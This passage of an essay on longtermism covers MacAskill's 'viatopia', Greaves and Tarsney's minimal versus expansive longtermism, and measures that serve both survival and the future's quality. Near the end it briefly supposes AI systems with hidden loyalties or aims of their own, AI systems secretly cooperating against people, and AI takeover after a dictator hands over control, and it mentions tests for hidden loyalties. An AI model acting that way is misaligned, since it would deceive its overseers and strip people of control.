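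Permanent choices about values are at least as hard, and waiting to make them can be very valuable. Suppose the right rule about digital minds would make the future one percent better and the wrong one would make it one percent worse. If people have a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly today, deciding now gains 0.2 percent on average. If a generation of thought would raise that chance to 90 percent, waiting gains 0.8 percent on average. Waiting is better unless someone else has more than about a one in three chance of permanently imposing the wrong rule in the meantime.

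Postponing particular irreversible decisions does not require slowing every use of AI, and some uses might help. Forethought recommends building AI tools for checking facts, forecasting, negotiating and advising governments before the most important decisions are made. An independent agency could rate AI models on whether they leave their users better informed. Donors could also fund philosophical research by AI systems as soon as the systems are good enough at it. The same technology could flood people with persuasive nonsense, but MacAskill thinks society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much.

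### Can rivals agree on more than survival?

Rival governments can agree to prevent extinction, but they disagree deeply about democracy, religion and individual rights. Some of them may therefore see an effort to give the future better values as an attempt to take control of it. If they responded by racing to build AI first, the effort could increase the risk of catastrophe. This is a good reason for diplomats to concentrate on survival, even if Maxipok is wrong about what is valuable.

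MacAskill proposes aiming for a good starting point instead of a particular destination. He calls this starting point "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible and people make major decisions thoughtfully. A socialist and a libertarian could both want this while hoping for very different futures, and people who are unsure what is best have reason to want it too.

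But viatopia is not neutral, because a government that wants one party or religion to rule forever has much to lose from it. No autocracy will sign a treaty whose stated purpose is to prevent autocracy. Rivals are more likely to accept narrow rules that protect each of them from defeat, such as a limit on claims in space or a promise to share power. They can support these rules out of self-interest, without agreeing on what is good.

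#### Acting on values that may be wrong

People who try to improve the future's values could make their own mistakes permanent. The danger is greatest when they try to help by gaining power, because they may be wrong about what is good, and power may change what they want.

MacAskill takes this seriously, but notes that the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage spent decades building influence before they succeeded. He generally prefers methods that work better for people who are right, such as public argument, and institutions that spread power instead of giving it to a favoured group. These approaches reduce the danger but don't remove it, because keeping options open may require enforcement, and an authority strong enough to stop everyone else from making permanent arrangements could become permanent itself.

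### Few kinds of action or many?

Even good proposals may be a poor use of effort. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) examined how much follows from the usual case for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. That case supports what they call minimal longtermism, the claim that donors, people choosing careers and some policymakers should put considerably more resources into reducing existential risks from technology.

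Expansive longtermism goes much further. It holds that a wide variety of actions can greatly improve the far future, that far-future effects decide which option is best in nearly every choice people make, and that this would remain true even if people devoted more than half of the world's income to the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think the view may be true but consider the arguments for it much more speculative.

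Greaves and Tarsney looked for actions other than risk reduction that would do more good in the far future than the best charities do now. Their most plausible candidates were investing money for later philanthropists to spend and helping humanity to settle space. They were much less sure about improving values and institutions, which enormous numbers of talented people have tried to do for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. They saw no clear way to make such improvements last, and thought any estimate of their value would depend almost entirely on personal judgement. They suggested that when evidence is this weak, perhaps people should assume that any one choice has an extremely small effect on the distant future, and revise that assumption only slightly.

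AI systems that enforce laws indefinitely could supply the missing mechanism. The point about crowding is also weaker for new and narrow questions. Many people have tried to spread democracy, but few have studied how to detect secret loyalties in military AI. The lack of good estimates is still a serious problem. MacAskill says he has not examined his proposals deeply and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful. Nobody has estimated the benefits of a clause in a space treaty, as people have tried to do for some work on risk. Greaves and Tarsney, for example, were convinced by an estimate that raising health systems everywhere to a minimum international standard would save more lives per dollar than malaria nets, even counting only its effect on the risk of extinction from pandemics.

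Grand challenges lie between the two kinds of longtermism. They include more than risk reduction, but the 0.1 percent threshold excludes nearly all everyday decisions. Greaves and Tarsney consider an argument that even the choice of breakfast matters for the far future, because a nutritious one makes people more productive and so affects economic growth. They find the argument suggestive but inconclusive, and any such effect would be far below the threshold.

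People also do not have to put everything into one kind of work. Greaves and Tarsney tentatively assume that each doubling of spending on a problem brings the same benefit. If so, it is best to divide money among problems in proportion to the benefit of a doubling on each. If doubling work on concentrated power did a tenth as much good as doubling work on AI safety, that work should receive a tenth as much. MacAskill estimated, in reply to Hutchinson, that it receives between a tenth and a hundredth as much. More spending on it would then be justified, even though AI safety should still receive most of the money.

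### Where the two priorities agree

Many measures would help with both survival and quality. Hutchinson cites pausing AI development, which gives more time to prepare for every kind of danger, and protecting whistleblowers in AI companies, who could reveal an unsafe system or a plan to seize power. Strong security makes it harder for thieves to steal a dangerous model and for executives to misuse it. Tests for hidden loyalties could reveal an AI system that serves a would-be dictator or has dangerous aims of its own. A dictator might also hand more control to AI systems to stay in power, making it easier for those systems to take over.

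Preventing war between great powers also serves both aims. Greaves and Tarsney recommend it because it reduces the risk of nuclear catastrophe. MacAskill adds that a war could destroy democracies and leave the survivors less trusting and less open to new moral ideas.

The priorities of ensuring survival and improving the future diverge when safety depends on restricting who can use AI. Someone worried only about takeover might keep capable systems away from most of the public and most government departments, in case the systems secretly cooperate against people. MacAskill fears that this could leave decision-makers without good advice when they need it most. Work on engineered pandemics that could kill everyone mainly helps humanity survive, while work on voting systems and the ownership of stars mainly affects how good the future is if it does.
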